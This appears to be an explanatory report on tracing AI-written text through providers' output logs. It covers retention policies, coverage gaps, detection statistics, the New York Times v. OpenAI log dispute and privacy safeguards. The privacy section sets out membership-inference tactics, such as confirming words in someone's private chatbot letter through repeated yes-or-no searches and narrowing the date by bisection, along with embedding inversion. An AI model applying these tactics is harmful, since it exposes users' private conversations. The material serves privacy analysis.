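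Independence is also harder to define when one of the two is a language model. Merton's scientists were independent in that they didn't know about each other's discovery, but they had read much of the same earlier work. The model has learned from a large part of what people have published, so it nearly always shares some background with the person. If an older text states the whole corner-shop argument, that text is a possible common source. If older texts only mention that corner shops have no loading bay and that milk crates are heavy, the model and the classmate may each have put the argument together for themselves. Which description fits depends on how much detail the teacher used when writing down the idea.

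### Proving that nobody has changed the log

All of this depends on dates and prompts in a record that the provider controls. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a provider could use its log to prove its innocence in a lawsuit over the origin of harmful text. The log would be stronger evidence if the provider couldn't secretly delete entries before presenting it.

*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called a Verifiable Conversation Transcript. The paper notes that chatbot conversations have already served as evidence in court, but their authenticity still depends on things like seized devices and trust in the company's records. Screenshots are easy to forge, and users can edit exported text.

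Their system uses a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters even one character. For each prompt and answer, the system computes

hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, prompt, answer, model settings, files, time).

Each hash includes the one before it, so changing an old message changes every later hash in that conversation. The system then combines the hashes of all a user's conversations into one account hash, which the user and the provider both sign digitally. If the provider later moved the corner-shop answer from 3 March to 11 March, the account hash would no longer match the signed one, and the provider couldn't forge the user's signature on a new one.

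The method adds little storage or processing time. With about 21 kilobytes of text per exchange, the extra data took up 0.9% as much space as the conversations. Adding a message to an account with 20 conversations took about 9 milliseconds in the prototype, not counting network delays or the time the model takes to answer.

Xing and colleagues have built only a prototype, and their security analysis doesn't cover users and providers who collude. If both sign a false date, the signatures will still be valid. An independent timestamp would make this harder. The user or provider either sends the hash to an outside service, which signs it together with the current time, or publishes it where many people will keep a copy. Nobody can compute the hash of a text that doesn't exist yet, so this proves that the text existed by that time. But the text may have existed for years before, so a signed timestamp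 also gives only the latest date it could have been written.

For the same reason, a provider can't use the method to authenticate old entries. Hashing an answer from November 2024 today would only prove that the answer exists today. But students and authors can protect themselves without the provider's help. The novelist could timestamp her chapter before pasting it into a chatbot, which would prove that her text existed before the output did.

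The transcripts also cover one account at a time. Xing and colleagues avoid putting everyone's conversations into one public log because that would expose private information. A user can therefore prove that an answer is genuine, but not that it was the first of its kind, since another account might contain an older one. The signatures don't establish who wrote a prompt either. If somebody pastes in another person's unpublished essay, the system will certify that the essay was in the conversation at that time.

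## Which AI outputs are missing from the logs?

A search of one provider's log can't find text from other companies' models, from models run on private computers, or from chats that the provider never stored, can't read or has deleted. These gaps slightly weaken a match as evidence, but they weaken a failed search much more. If the search finds nothing, the teacher has learned little about where the milk essay came from.

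### Other providers and open-weight models

If the student got her answer from Claude, a search of OpenAI's log won't find it. Krishna and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, along with the lack of a central log for open-weight models. They noted in 2023 that most major companies ran their models only on their own servers, but that is much less true now.

Software developers can reach hundreds of models through the OpenRouter marketplace. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most-used models there were all open-weight and came from Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. In the week of 5 to 11 October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens, while Claude Opus 5.5 came eighth with 5 trillion, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models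 take top five positions* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 111 of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to 22 November, but this total doesn't separate open-weight models from the rest.

TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on a similar service, run by the company Vercel, rose from 13% in April 2026 to 56% in August. They accounted for only 14% of the spending, so a token from an open-weight model cost, on average, about an eighth as much as one from a closed model.

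These services cover only part of the market. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* points out that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the big cloud companies. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI alone was processing about 150 trillion tokens a week from other companies' software. The marketplace figures also leave out ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and a student writing an essay is more likely to use ChatGPT than OpenRouter. Tunguz, an investor who analysed the OpenRouter data, thinks open models still handle only a fraction of all AI use.

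Output from an open-weight model can also end up in a log. When somebody uses one through OpenRouter or Vercel, it runs on some company's servers, and that company could store the output just as OpenAI does. The difficulty is that many companies can host the same model, each with its own log and rules, and the model's developer may never see most of the output.

When somebody runs a model on their own computer, no company can log the output. No marketplace counts those tokens either, so this gap in the logs is the hardest to measure. It is also the only gap that companies couldn't close by agreement with each other.

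### How long do the largest providers keep outputs?

These are the terms for the three best-known chatbots in late 2026:

| Chatbot | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes a chat | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept until the user deletes them | Erased within 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Erased, except for chats that human reviewers have read | 72 hours |
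| Claude | No fixed limit | Erased within 30 days | Up to 30 days on business accounts |

They come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for individuals) and *How long do you store my organization's data?* (for businesses). All three companies keep some data longer for legal or security reasons.

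Providers usually keep records of requests sent by software for less time. OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs of such requests for up to 30 days by default, and Anthropic normally deletes requests and answers within 30 days. So if the student used a homework app built on one of these companies' models, the provider's copy could be gone in a month even if she never deleted anything.

The chatbot wrote the milk answer at 16:12 on 3 March, and the student handed in her essay on 10 March. If she had used a temporary chat in Gemini, Google would normally have deleted its copy on 6 March, four days before the teacher saw the essay. If she had used the homework app, the copy would have lasted until 2 April at the latest. An ordinary ChatGPT chat could stay in the log for years, but she could delete it as soon as she had copied what she needed. The log would then keep it for at most 30 days, so the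 teacher can't count on having that long.

Short retention also makes it harder to find out when an idea first appeared in a log, because the earliest surviving match is always recent, however old the idea is. The oldest entry with the corner-shop argument was from November 2024. A 30-day log would have lost it by mid-December 2024, and Gemini's default setting would have removed it in May 2026.

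Some copies last longer than the chat itself. Google keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them, even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years, with identifying details removed, if the user allows training on them. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its safety systems flag them as breaking its rules.

A search of these copies might still find the milk answer. But Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, and Anthropic's training copies don't identify the user. So a match could show that the model once wrote something similar, but not that the student received that answer, which was the most useful evidence against her.

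### Business contracts and encrypted services

Some business customers have contracts, usually called *zero data retention*, under which the provider keeps none of their prompts or outputs. A search would miss these outputs even if it ran five minutes after the model answered. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's responses once it has processed a request. Google offers the same for its Gemini services under certain conditions, according to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*.

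Anthropic tried to close this gap for its most capable models, though for security rather than to trace text. In June 2026 it began requiring all customers to accept 30 days of storage for its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

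Many customers objected, and Anthropic has since changed how the data is stored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that puts the 30-day record in the customer's own cloud account. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that these customers hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the record for signs of an attack and alerts both Anthropic and the customer if it finds any, but Anthropic can't read the text behind the alert. While Anthropic introduces the system, it also offers some customers zero retention for their internal use of the Fable models, according to its *Covered Models*.

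These outputs are kept for a month, but in many separate accounts that Anthropic can't open. The scans suggest that software could search a customer's account for a candidate text and return only a yes or no. But each customer would have to agree, and a bank, for example, has little reason to let an outsider search its employees' conversations.

Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a method called private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. OpenAI would then have no readable text to log.

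It is hard to say how much text these arrangements remove, because the published terms don't give their share of traffic. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the 100 largest US companies, which shows a lot of interest. The gap in the logs is probably small for school essays and much larger for consultants' reports or legal documents.

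### What does "no match" mean?

Let *c* be the coverage, the share of AI-derived texts whose source is still in a log that the search can read. It is the product of several shares. Suppose that 80% of AI-derived essays come from participating providers, that those providers stored 90% of the outputs in readable form, and that 83% of the stored outputs remain when the teacher searches. Coverage is then 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.83, or about 60%. These figures are invented because nobody has good data on any of these three shares.

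If the log contains the sources of a share *c* of all AI-derived texts, and the search finds a share *d* of those texts, then it finds *c* × *d* of all AI-derived texts. With 60% coverage and an 80% detection rate, the search finds 48% of them.

Now suppose the teacher submits 200 essays, half of them derived from AI output, and the false positive rate is 1%. The search reports a match for 48 of the 100 AI-derived essays and 1 of the 100 others. That leaves 151 essays with no match, 52 of them AI-derived. A "no match" result therefore lowers the chance that an essay is AI-derived from 50% to only 34%.

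In general, if the chance was 50% beforehand and the false positive rate is f, the chance after no match is

(1 − cd) / ((1 − cd) + (1 − f)).

The last column uses the 10% detection rate from the range guessed earlier for retellings from memory:

| Coverage | Chance of AI origin after no match, 80% detection | Chance of AI origin after no match, 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 48% |
| 60% | 34% | 49% |
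| 30% | 43% | 49% |

Finding no match for a retelling is almost worthless as evidence, however complete the log is. With paraphrases, gaps in the log matter more than the quality of the search, since 40 of the 52 essays that the search missed had no source in the log. Even with a perfect search, an essay with no match would have a 29% chance of having come from an AI.

Gaps in the logs do less harm to the reliability of a match. If 5% of essays derive from AI output, a match is correct 81% of the time with full coverage and 72% of the time with 60% coverage. The rate falls because the search finds fewer true cases while the number of false alarms stays the same.

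A search that finds no match can still be strong evidence on a narrower question, such as whether a text came from one student's account. Suppose the provider stored every answer in that account for the week of the assignment, and the candidate is a long text that nobody has reworded. If the text came from that account, a search should find it, so finding no match would nearly rule out the account as the source. The student could still have used a different chatbot.

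The same limit applies to a company that wants to prove in court that its model did not write a harmful text. If some of its customers have zero-retention contracts, the company can only prove that the text is absent from the outputs it kept. A useful search result would therefore include the dates and services the log covers and the kinds of accounts it leaves out.

### Joining several companies' logs

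The simplest way to increase coverage is to send the candidate text to every provider. Each search has its own chance of a coincidental match, so ten independent searches with a 1% false positive rate produce at least one false match for

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

of innocent texts. This can make a match *less* convincing than a search of a single log. Suppose one provider covers 30% of AI-derived essays and all ten together cover 60%. With 80% detection, the single search has a likelihood ratio of 24% / 1%, or 24, while the combined search has 48% / 9.6%, or 5. Starting from an even chance, a match in the single log is right 96% of the time and a match somewhere among the ten is right only 83% of the time.

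Stricter thresholds solve most of this problem. If each provider allows a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate returns to about 1%. If that lowers detection from 80% to, say, 70%, the combined search still finds 42% of AI-derived essays, with a likelihood ratio of 42. Joining logs is therefore worthwhile, but only if someone sets the thresholds for all providers together.

The 9.6% figure also depends on the false matches being independent. They probably aren't, because different companies' models often produce the same ideas. An innocent essay on a popular subject may match in six logs, and one on an obscure subject in none. The share of innocent essays with at least one match would then be lower than 9.6%, but the essays that did match would often match in several logs and so look especially guilty. A teacher might take six matches as six pieces of evidence. If the student consulted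 only one chatbot, at least five of the matches aren't her source, and the number of matches mainly shows that the idea is common.

Every provider could also send a fingerprint of each output, instead of the text, to a *shared index*. The fingerprint could be a set of hashes, one for every sequence of five words. This works for exact copies but badly for paraphrases, because changing a word in the middle of a passage changes all five sequences that contain it. If rewording replaced 60% of the words at random, each sequence would have about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of staying intact. A 300-word passage would keep about three of its 296 sequences, and those might be common phrases such as "at the back of the".

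Embeddings work much better on reworded text, but every provider would have to use the same encoder, because embeddings from different encoders can't be meaningfully compared. Switching to a better encoder later would also be difficult, because the providers would have to compute new embeddings from the original texts, many of which they would have deleted by then.

Krishna and colleagues came closest to testing a shared index when they pooled three models' answers to the same questions. Pooling lowered detection by less than 3 points with BM25 and by up to 12 with P-SP, so the loss is tolerable for BM25, at least with three models. But any score above the threshold counted as a success, even if the closest answer came from the wrong model. The results therefore don't show how often a shared index would identify the right provider.

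The most practical arrangement seems to be an independent *clearing house* that passes each candidate text to the providers, who search their own logs and send back their best scores. The clearing house could test every log with the same set of old human essays, set thresholds that keep the total false positive rate at 1%, and report how many logs matched. The providers could use different encoders and wouldn't have to share their data with each other. The clearing house would need money and the cooperation of competitors, and smaller companies that host open-weight models might not join. It also couldn't search for outputs from zero-retention services or from models run on a student's laptop.

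### What can watermarks and classifiers cover?

Ghosal and colleagues class both log searches and watermarks as "prepared" detectors because both need the provider to act when the model writes the text. Both therefore fail when someone runs an open-weight model privately. Krishna and colleagues explain that a watermark comes from the software that chooses the words, not from the model's files, so someone who runs the model at home can leave it out.

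Watermarks do have an advantage over logs in the other gaps, because the pattern is in the text itself and remains after the provider deletes its copy. A provider could watermark an answer for a zero-retention customer and recognise it a year later, as long as nobody had reworded it much.

Classifiers need no preparation, so they can examine text from any model, though humanizers still defeat some of them.

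A classifier could catch some of the AI-derived essays that the log search missed. Suppose it flagged 60% of those 52 essays and had a 1% false positive rate. Neither method would then have reported about 119 essays, of which about 21 would be AI-derived, so the chance that an unreported essay was AI-derived would fall from 34% to 18%. However, the classifier couldn't identify the source of the essays it flagged, and it couldn't detect an AI's idea that the student had put in her own words.

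### Can anyone who wants to avoid a log do so?

The case for searching logs despite the gaps is that most people use a few large services and take no precautions. The marketplace figures don't really contradict this, because they mostly reflect developers looking for cheap models. Even among Vercel's customers, 64% of spending went to Anthropic in August, according to TechCentral.ie. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, also reports that companies need more technical expertise to run an open-weight model privately and may have to give up the most advanced capabilities.

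Those drawbacks matter to a bank but would hardly stop a student. A small model on a home computer can explain why shops keep milk at the back, and starting a temporary chat takes no expertise.

People also change their behaviour when they know a company keeps records. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Nvidia restricted Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own for confidential projects. In the same article, John Strand, who owns a security company, advises anyone who can't accept 30 days of storage to run an open-weight model on their own equipment. These companies were protecting trade secrets, but students might react similarly if their school announced that it would search chatbot logs. Estimates of how much AI output the logs cover would then be too high if they were based on today's habits.

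Both views can be right, because they concern different people. Suppose 100 students borrow from AI. Ninety use an ordinary chatbot account and leave the chat in their history, while ten use a temporary chat or a private model. A search with 80% detection finds 72 of the 100, which is a good result for a school that wants to know how common borrowing is, but it finds none of the ten who were careful. Among people running a disinformation campaign, the proportions might be reversed, with ninety being careful and only ten using ordinary accounts. The search would then find only 8 of the 100, and if a text had a 50% chance of coming from AI before the search, a "no match" would lower that chance only to 48%.

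## Has any provider searched its stored outputs in practice?

Providers have searched their stored outputs several times, mostly for exact or nearly exact copies, but none seems to have published how well such a search finds reworded text. The best-documented examples come from OpenAI, which built search tools for images and video and has argued in court for years about its text logs.

### Images, video and sound

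Sora was OpenAI's video generator. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI said it had internal reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", built on earlier systems for ChatGPT's images and the first version of Sora. These tools are essentially an output-log search for video.

OpenAI gave no detection rate or false positive rate. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published the same day, made a weaker claim, that the tools would "help assess" whether a video or sound came from OpenAI's products. The tools were internal, so a journalist with a suspicious clip couldn't run the search herself. OpenAI repeated the stronger claim in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), a month before it closed Sora on 26 April 2026.

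High accuracy is plausible for copies. OpenAI didn't describe its method, but a common one shrinks a picture to an 8 × 8 grid and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Compressing the picture might change 3 of the 64 digits, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. People who repost a clip usually keep nearly every frame, which makes the search about as easy as finding a lightly edited text. If someone filmed her own version of the scene, every frame would be different and this method would miss it.

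Music has a similar system. In 2025 Udio, which generates songs, and Audible Magic, which identifies recordings for streaming services, announced that they would fingerprint Udio's tracks when they are created. A streaming service can then check an uploaded song against Audible Magic's database. This is close to what Krishna and colleagues proposed for text, except that an outside company runs the search. An audio fingerprint normally identifies a particular recording, so it may not match a new recording of someone singing the same tune.

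OpenAI has announced nothing comparable for text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes signed metadata and watermarks, and a public tool that checks images for them. The tool has also checked audio since July. In October OpenAI extended this work to text, but only in the EU, to comply with the AI Act. The statement doesn't mention searching stored outputs. A watermark can't replace the log as evidence of who received an answer. Anthropic's text watermark, for example, contains no information about the customer or the prompt, according to InfoQ (2026).

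### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train models, and alleged that ChatGPT sometimes repeats them. Other newspapers and a group of authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York is handling them all together. To learn how often ChatGPT repeats an article, somebody has to search the output log. Like a teacher checking whether a student's text derives from an output, the newspapers need to compare a known text with a large store of outputs, but they are looking for outputs that derive from that text.

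The two sides first fought over whether OpenAI had to keep its output log. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data that it would otherwise delete. According to a follow-up order of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI objected that it was already keeping "tens of billions of conversations", so the few it had destroyed could hardly matter.

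A stored conversation isn't necessarily searchable. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say in their July motion for sanctions that OpenAI keeps recent outputs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. They say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations after the Times sued, and continued to delete others after Wang's order.

The newspapers originally asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) puts this at 0.5% of the logs, but if OpenAI kept tens of billions of conversations, the share is below 0.2%. A sample of that size is good for estimating how often something happens, but it is nearly useless for tracing one student's answer because it leaves out almost all of the log.

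In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind about handing over the whole sample and proposed to run keyword searches and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the claim that outputs copied articles, and that the newspapers conceded this. In another copyright case, Anthropic had offered 5 million prompts and outputs without filtering them for relevance, but OpenAI (2025) replied that the judge there never had to decide whether unfiltered production was appropriate.

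Wang rejected the keyword proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Lee explains that the courts considered the other conversations relevant too, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs' works. Stein also thought Wang had adequately protected users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

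Neither judge based the decision on how well keyword searches work. Such searches would probably have found many exact quotations, but an answer that retold a Times investigation in new words, without naming the newspaper, might have contained none of the keywords.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after using an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. The newspapers complain that even this version hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search. Any provider that removes personal details from its log risks the same problem, since rare words such as names help BM25 find reworded text.

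### What could OpenAI already search?

Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, told the court in May 2025 that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content. He said it would have to build a system to look for matching or similar strings of words.

The newspapers now say that this was false. They rely on Monaco's testimony from April 2026, much of which is blacked out in the public version of their motion. By their account, OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations and removed personal details from them by June 2023, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe to study and prevent the repetition of copyrighted text. A second set held another 10 million. The newspapers also say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its logs of requests from other companies' software for the examples of copying in the newspaper's complaint.

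Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang had already ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million conversations in March 2026. These are presumably the same two sets. In May, OpenAI said the larger set had been available for inspection among its training data since April 2025. The newspapers reply that OpenAI either produced it by accident or hid it there.

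On 14 August, OpenAI asked the court to reject sanctions, arguing that it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, 2026). OpenAI also says the complaints mischaracterize routine legal practice (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The dispute over sanctions appears to be unresolved. As of 2 November, the judge had also not decided the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

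The two sides' statements are partly compatible. A company can have a searchable set of 88 million conversations and still be unable to search tens of billions of compressed ones. OpenAI drew roughly this distinction when it told the court that it couldn't search *all* its outputs for *any* training data. But Monaco's statement in May 2025 was about "a large dataset", and 78 million conversations seem to qualify as one. The redactions hide what the Giraffe tests looked for, which may have been only exact strings.

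Searching the outputs probably took far less time than preparing them. The sample of 20 million conversations contained at least 95 million outputs, so at the same rate 88 million conversations would contain about 420 million. At the speed that Krishna and colleagues measured on a 14-core processor, comparing one candidate with all of them would take about 28 seconds. Monaco estimated that removing personal details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it.

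### Why a Bloom filter misses paraphrases

Project Giraffe also produced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. The newspapers' motion blacks out the filter's name, but OpenAI (2026) describes a Bloom filter in its September brief against the authors. As the model writes, this filter checks each output against sequences of words from the training data. OpenAI chose sequences that its tests had shown the models were especially likely to repeat. The filter therefore holds pieces of human writing, not the model's outputs.

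A *Bloom filter* is a compact way to check whether something belongs to a set. It starts as a long row of zeros. To add a sequence of words, the program computes several hashes, each of which gives a position in the row, and changes those positions to 1. To check a new sequence, it computes the same hashes and looks up their positions. If any position is still 0, nobody ever added that sequence. If they are all 1, somebody probably did, although other sequences may have filled those positions by chance. With m positions, k hashes and n stored sequences, the chance of such a false alarm is about

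(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With ten bits per sequence and seven hashes, the false positive rate is 0.8%. A billion sequences would then take up 1.25 gigabytes, regardless of their length.

The filter misses paraphrases for the same reason as the five-word fingerprints that providers could send to a shared index. "Refrigerated lorries unload there" and "Chilled lorries unload there" lead to unrelated positions in the row, so the row doesn't show that they are similar. Longer sequences are even less likely to stay intact. With 60% of the words replaced, the chance is about 1% for five words and 0.01% for ten.

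OpenAI says it used a Bloom filter because checking every output against all of its training data was infeasible. OLMoTrace checks outputs of its own models against all of their training data, taking an average of 4.5 seconds per output. On the earlier estimate of 134 billion replies a month, ChatGPT writes about 50,000 replies a second, so OpenAI's claim that checking every output was infeasible is believable.

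A provider could also fill a Bloom filter with its own outputs. At about 375 words per reply, a filter covering every ten-word sequence from a month of ChatGPT replies would take roughly 60 TB, compared with 330 TB for the full text. Even after deleting the replies, the provider could tell a teacher that one of them had probably contained a particular sentence. But it couldn't say when the model wrote the sentence or who received it, because the filter stores neither.

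### What the searches found

Both sides have now searched the conversations for the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI gives these results in its brief against the authors and in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief against the newspapers:

| Who searched | Looking for | Conversations | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 20 million | 14 |
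| The authors' side | 212 books | 108 million | 31 |
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million | 24 |

The matches were short. Of the 14 book passages that OpenAI's expert found, 12 had no more than 32 words, and the longest had 122. The longest match in the newspapers' cases had 43 words. The newspapers' experts reported rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, the highest of which was about the same as the rate OpenAI's expert reported.

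These searches show that people can look for known texts in a hundred million conversations, and that long verbatim repetition is rare in ordinary use. But the findings come from OpenAI's summaries of evidence that is still in dispute. The newspapers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations first chosen because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 after a processing error. As a result, they argue, the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

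The two counts for books are also hard to reconcile. The 108 million conversations are presumably the sample of 20 million plus the Giraffe sets of 78 and 10 million. If they contained matches at the rate that OpenAI's expert found, the authors' side should have found about 76 instead of 31. The Giraffe conversations also date from before OpenAI introduced its filter, so they should contain more repetition. The authors' side may have used a stricter definition of a match, and a count is hard to interpret without knowing that definition. People may also have used ChatGPT differently in its first months.

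A log also contains only responses to what users happened to ask. In a separate test, the authors' expert sent OpenAI's models more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which contained passages from the books with instructions to continue them. The longest unbroken passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. The model could evidently reproduce far more than the searches of real conversations had found.

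### Working back from a post or a prompt

OpenAI's security staff also link outputs to public text. The company publishes threat reports about people who use its models for propaganda, fraud and hacking. In February 2025 it described a group of accounts, probably Chinese in origin, that had generated Spanish articles criticising the United States. Investigators found that Latin American news sites had published some of the articles.

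Investigators often start with suspicious accounts and then look for their outputs online, while the teacher starts with a text and looks for its source. Investigators can also start with public activity. In August 2024, OpenAI used information from Microsoft about an Iranian propaganda campaign to find ChatGPT accounts that were writing for it. The reports show that investigators can link posts to accounts, but they don't test how reliably a search of stored outputs would do so. They leave out the links that investigators missed, and investigators can also use clues such as payment details, login times and prompts.

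In October 2025 Forbes reported on a US warrant that ordered OpenAI to identify a user from what he had typed into ChatGPT. The man, whom investigators suspected of running child abuse websites, had told an undercover agent about two harmless conversations with the chatbot. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. OpenAI supplied some data, but investigators had identified him from other things he had told the agent.

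A known prompt is about the easiest thing to search for, especially one as odd as this, because the provider can match the exact words and needs no similarity threshold. If the agent had known only that the suspect once asked about a detective meeting an alien, the search could have returned many innocent people's accounts.

### Did anyone test paraphrases or ideas?

The search for the 212 books came closest of these cases to testing whether paraphrases can be found, because OpenAI's expert also counted nearly verbatim passages. But it doesn't give a detection rate for paraphrases, since nobody knows how many reworded passages the logs contain.

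None of the cases tested whether a search could find ideas, and copyright law gave the two sides little reason to try. The newspapers complain that ChatGPT closely summarises their articles, but the court had already ruled that two works aren't legally similar if they share only facts and ideas, as OpenAI points out in its brief. A perfect search for ideas might therefore have found thousands of retold articles without helping the newspapers win.

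Researchers could use the conversations that both sides now hold to test this kind of search properly. They could choose 1,000 outputs, have people paraphrase half of them and retell the rest from memory, and add essays on the same subjects by people who hadn't seen the outputs. Searching the conversations for all of these texts would give the first detection and false positive rates for human rewording in a real log. The court would probably have to approve this, because a protective order covers the conversations.

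## Who could be allowed to search, and at what cost to users' privacy?

Courts and a few vetted people could probably search an output log without exposing much of it. But a search service open to everyone would let people check their guesses about each other's private chats, even if it only answered yes or no.

Suppose a dairy driver asks a chatbot to write a letter asking his manager, Mrs Pell, for six weeks off for alcohol treatment. The provider logs the letter. A colleague who suspects something writes a similar letter, searches for it and gets a match. He now has good reason to think that one of Mrs Pell's drivers asked for such a letter. Krishna and colleagues warn of this risk, which security researchers call *membership inference* because it involves finding out whether a particular text is in a private collection. Outputs can contain private information because models repeat what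 users put in their prompts.

Yes-or-no answers can reveal single words. Suppose the search reports a match when the F1 score is above 0.70, and the letter and the colleague's guess have 20 words each. If they share 14 words, the score is exactly 0.70 and the answer is no. If he then changes "depression" to "alcohol", and "alcohol" is the right word, they share 15 words, the score rises to 0.75 and the answer becomes yes. To find a starting point, he can take a guess that matches and replace words with nonsense until it stops matching. With 50 possible conditions to try, he needs at most 50 more searches.

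The date filter that Krishna and colleagues suggest for teachers would also help him. Once he has a match, he can search half of the year, then half of what remains, and so on, and after nine searches he knows the day.

A match for an ordinary letter requesting leave would reveal almost nothing about a user, because thousands of people ask for such letters. But the rare details that make a match strong evidence of borrowing often also identify a person, so a provider can't remove the privacy risk without making the search less useful.

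### The proposed safeguards

Krishna and colleagues propose these safeguards, each of which has a cost:

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only vetted users, who agree not to misuse the search | Keeps out most people who want to spy on someone | Accused students and journalists may have no access |
| Yes-or-no answers | Hides the text of other people's chats | The teacher can't see the passage, its date or the prompt |
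| Query limits | Slow down guessing | A class of 30 essays, split into 19 chunks each, needs 570 searches |
| Removal of private details | Hides names and addresses | The search loses rare words that help it find reworded text |
| Added noise | Makes each answer uncertain | A match becomes weaker evidence |

Vetting seems the most useful, because a teacher who misuses the search has something to lose. Vetting also makes query limits more effective. Krishna and colleagues suggest limits for each IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), but the driver's colleague could get around these by using several connections. He would find it harder to get several vetted accounts.

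Removing private details protects users less than it seems to. Without Mrs Pell's name, the letter might still mention a milk round, a village and six weeks' leave, which could be enough for a colleague to recognise the driver. Krishna and colleagues also want providers to discourage users from typing in sensitive data, but the driver had to mention the treatment in the letter.

### How much noise would be enough?

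The standard way to add noise with a guarantee is *differential privacy*. The provider chooses a number ε, and no single answer can then multiply anyone's odds that a particular text is in the log by more than e^ε. For a yes-or-no search, the provider can achieve this by giving the true answer with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer the rest of the time. The table shows the effect on a search that would otherwise have an 80% detection rate, a 1% false positive rate and a likelihood ratio of 80:

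| ε | True answers | Most that one answer can multiply the odds | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 | 14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 | 48 |

With ε at 1, the driver has fairly good protection against a single guess. But if 5% of essays derive from the log, a match raises the chance that a particular essay came from it to only 11%, which is useless to the teacher. With ε at 5, both the teacher and the colleague get decent evidence. No value of ε can help the teacher and still protect the driver from the colleague, because the teacher and the colleague are both asking whether the model wrote something like this.

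Repeated searches also weaken the protection that noise gives. Ten slightly different guesses, each at ε = 1, can together multiply the odds by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the provider would also need to limit queries. Noise works much better for statistics, such as how many thousands of outputs mention the lorries, because a small random error hardly affects a large total.

### Storing embeddings instead of text

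A provider could delete its outputs and keep only their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that people can't read. This protects users' privacy only weakly, because a program can often turn the numbers back into words.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested a program called vec2text, which works in three steps:

1. One model guesses a text from the embedding.
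2. The program computes the guess's own embedding and compares it with the target.
3. A second model uses the difference to correct the guess.

The program repeated the last two steps up to five times. Elaasar and Lopes tried it on single sentences of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 examples of each kind. These are the shares that it recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces:

| Encoder | Health-related requests | General requests |
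|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
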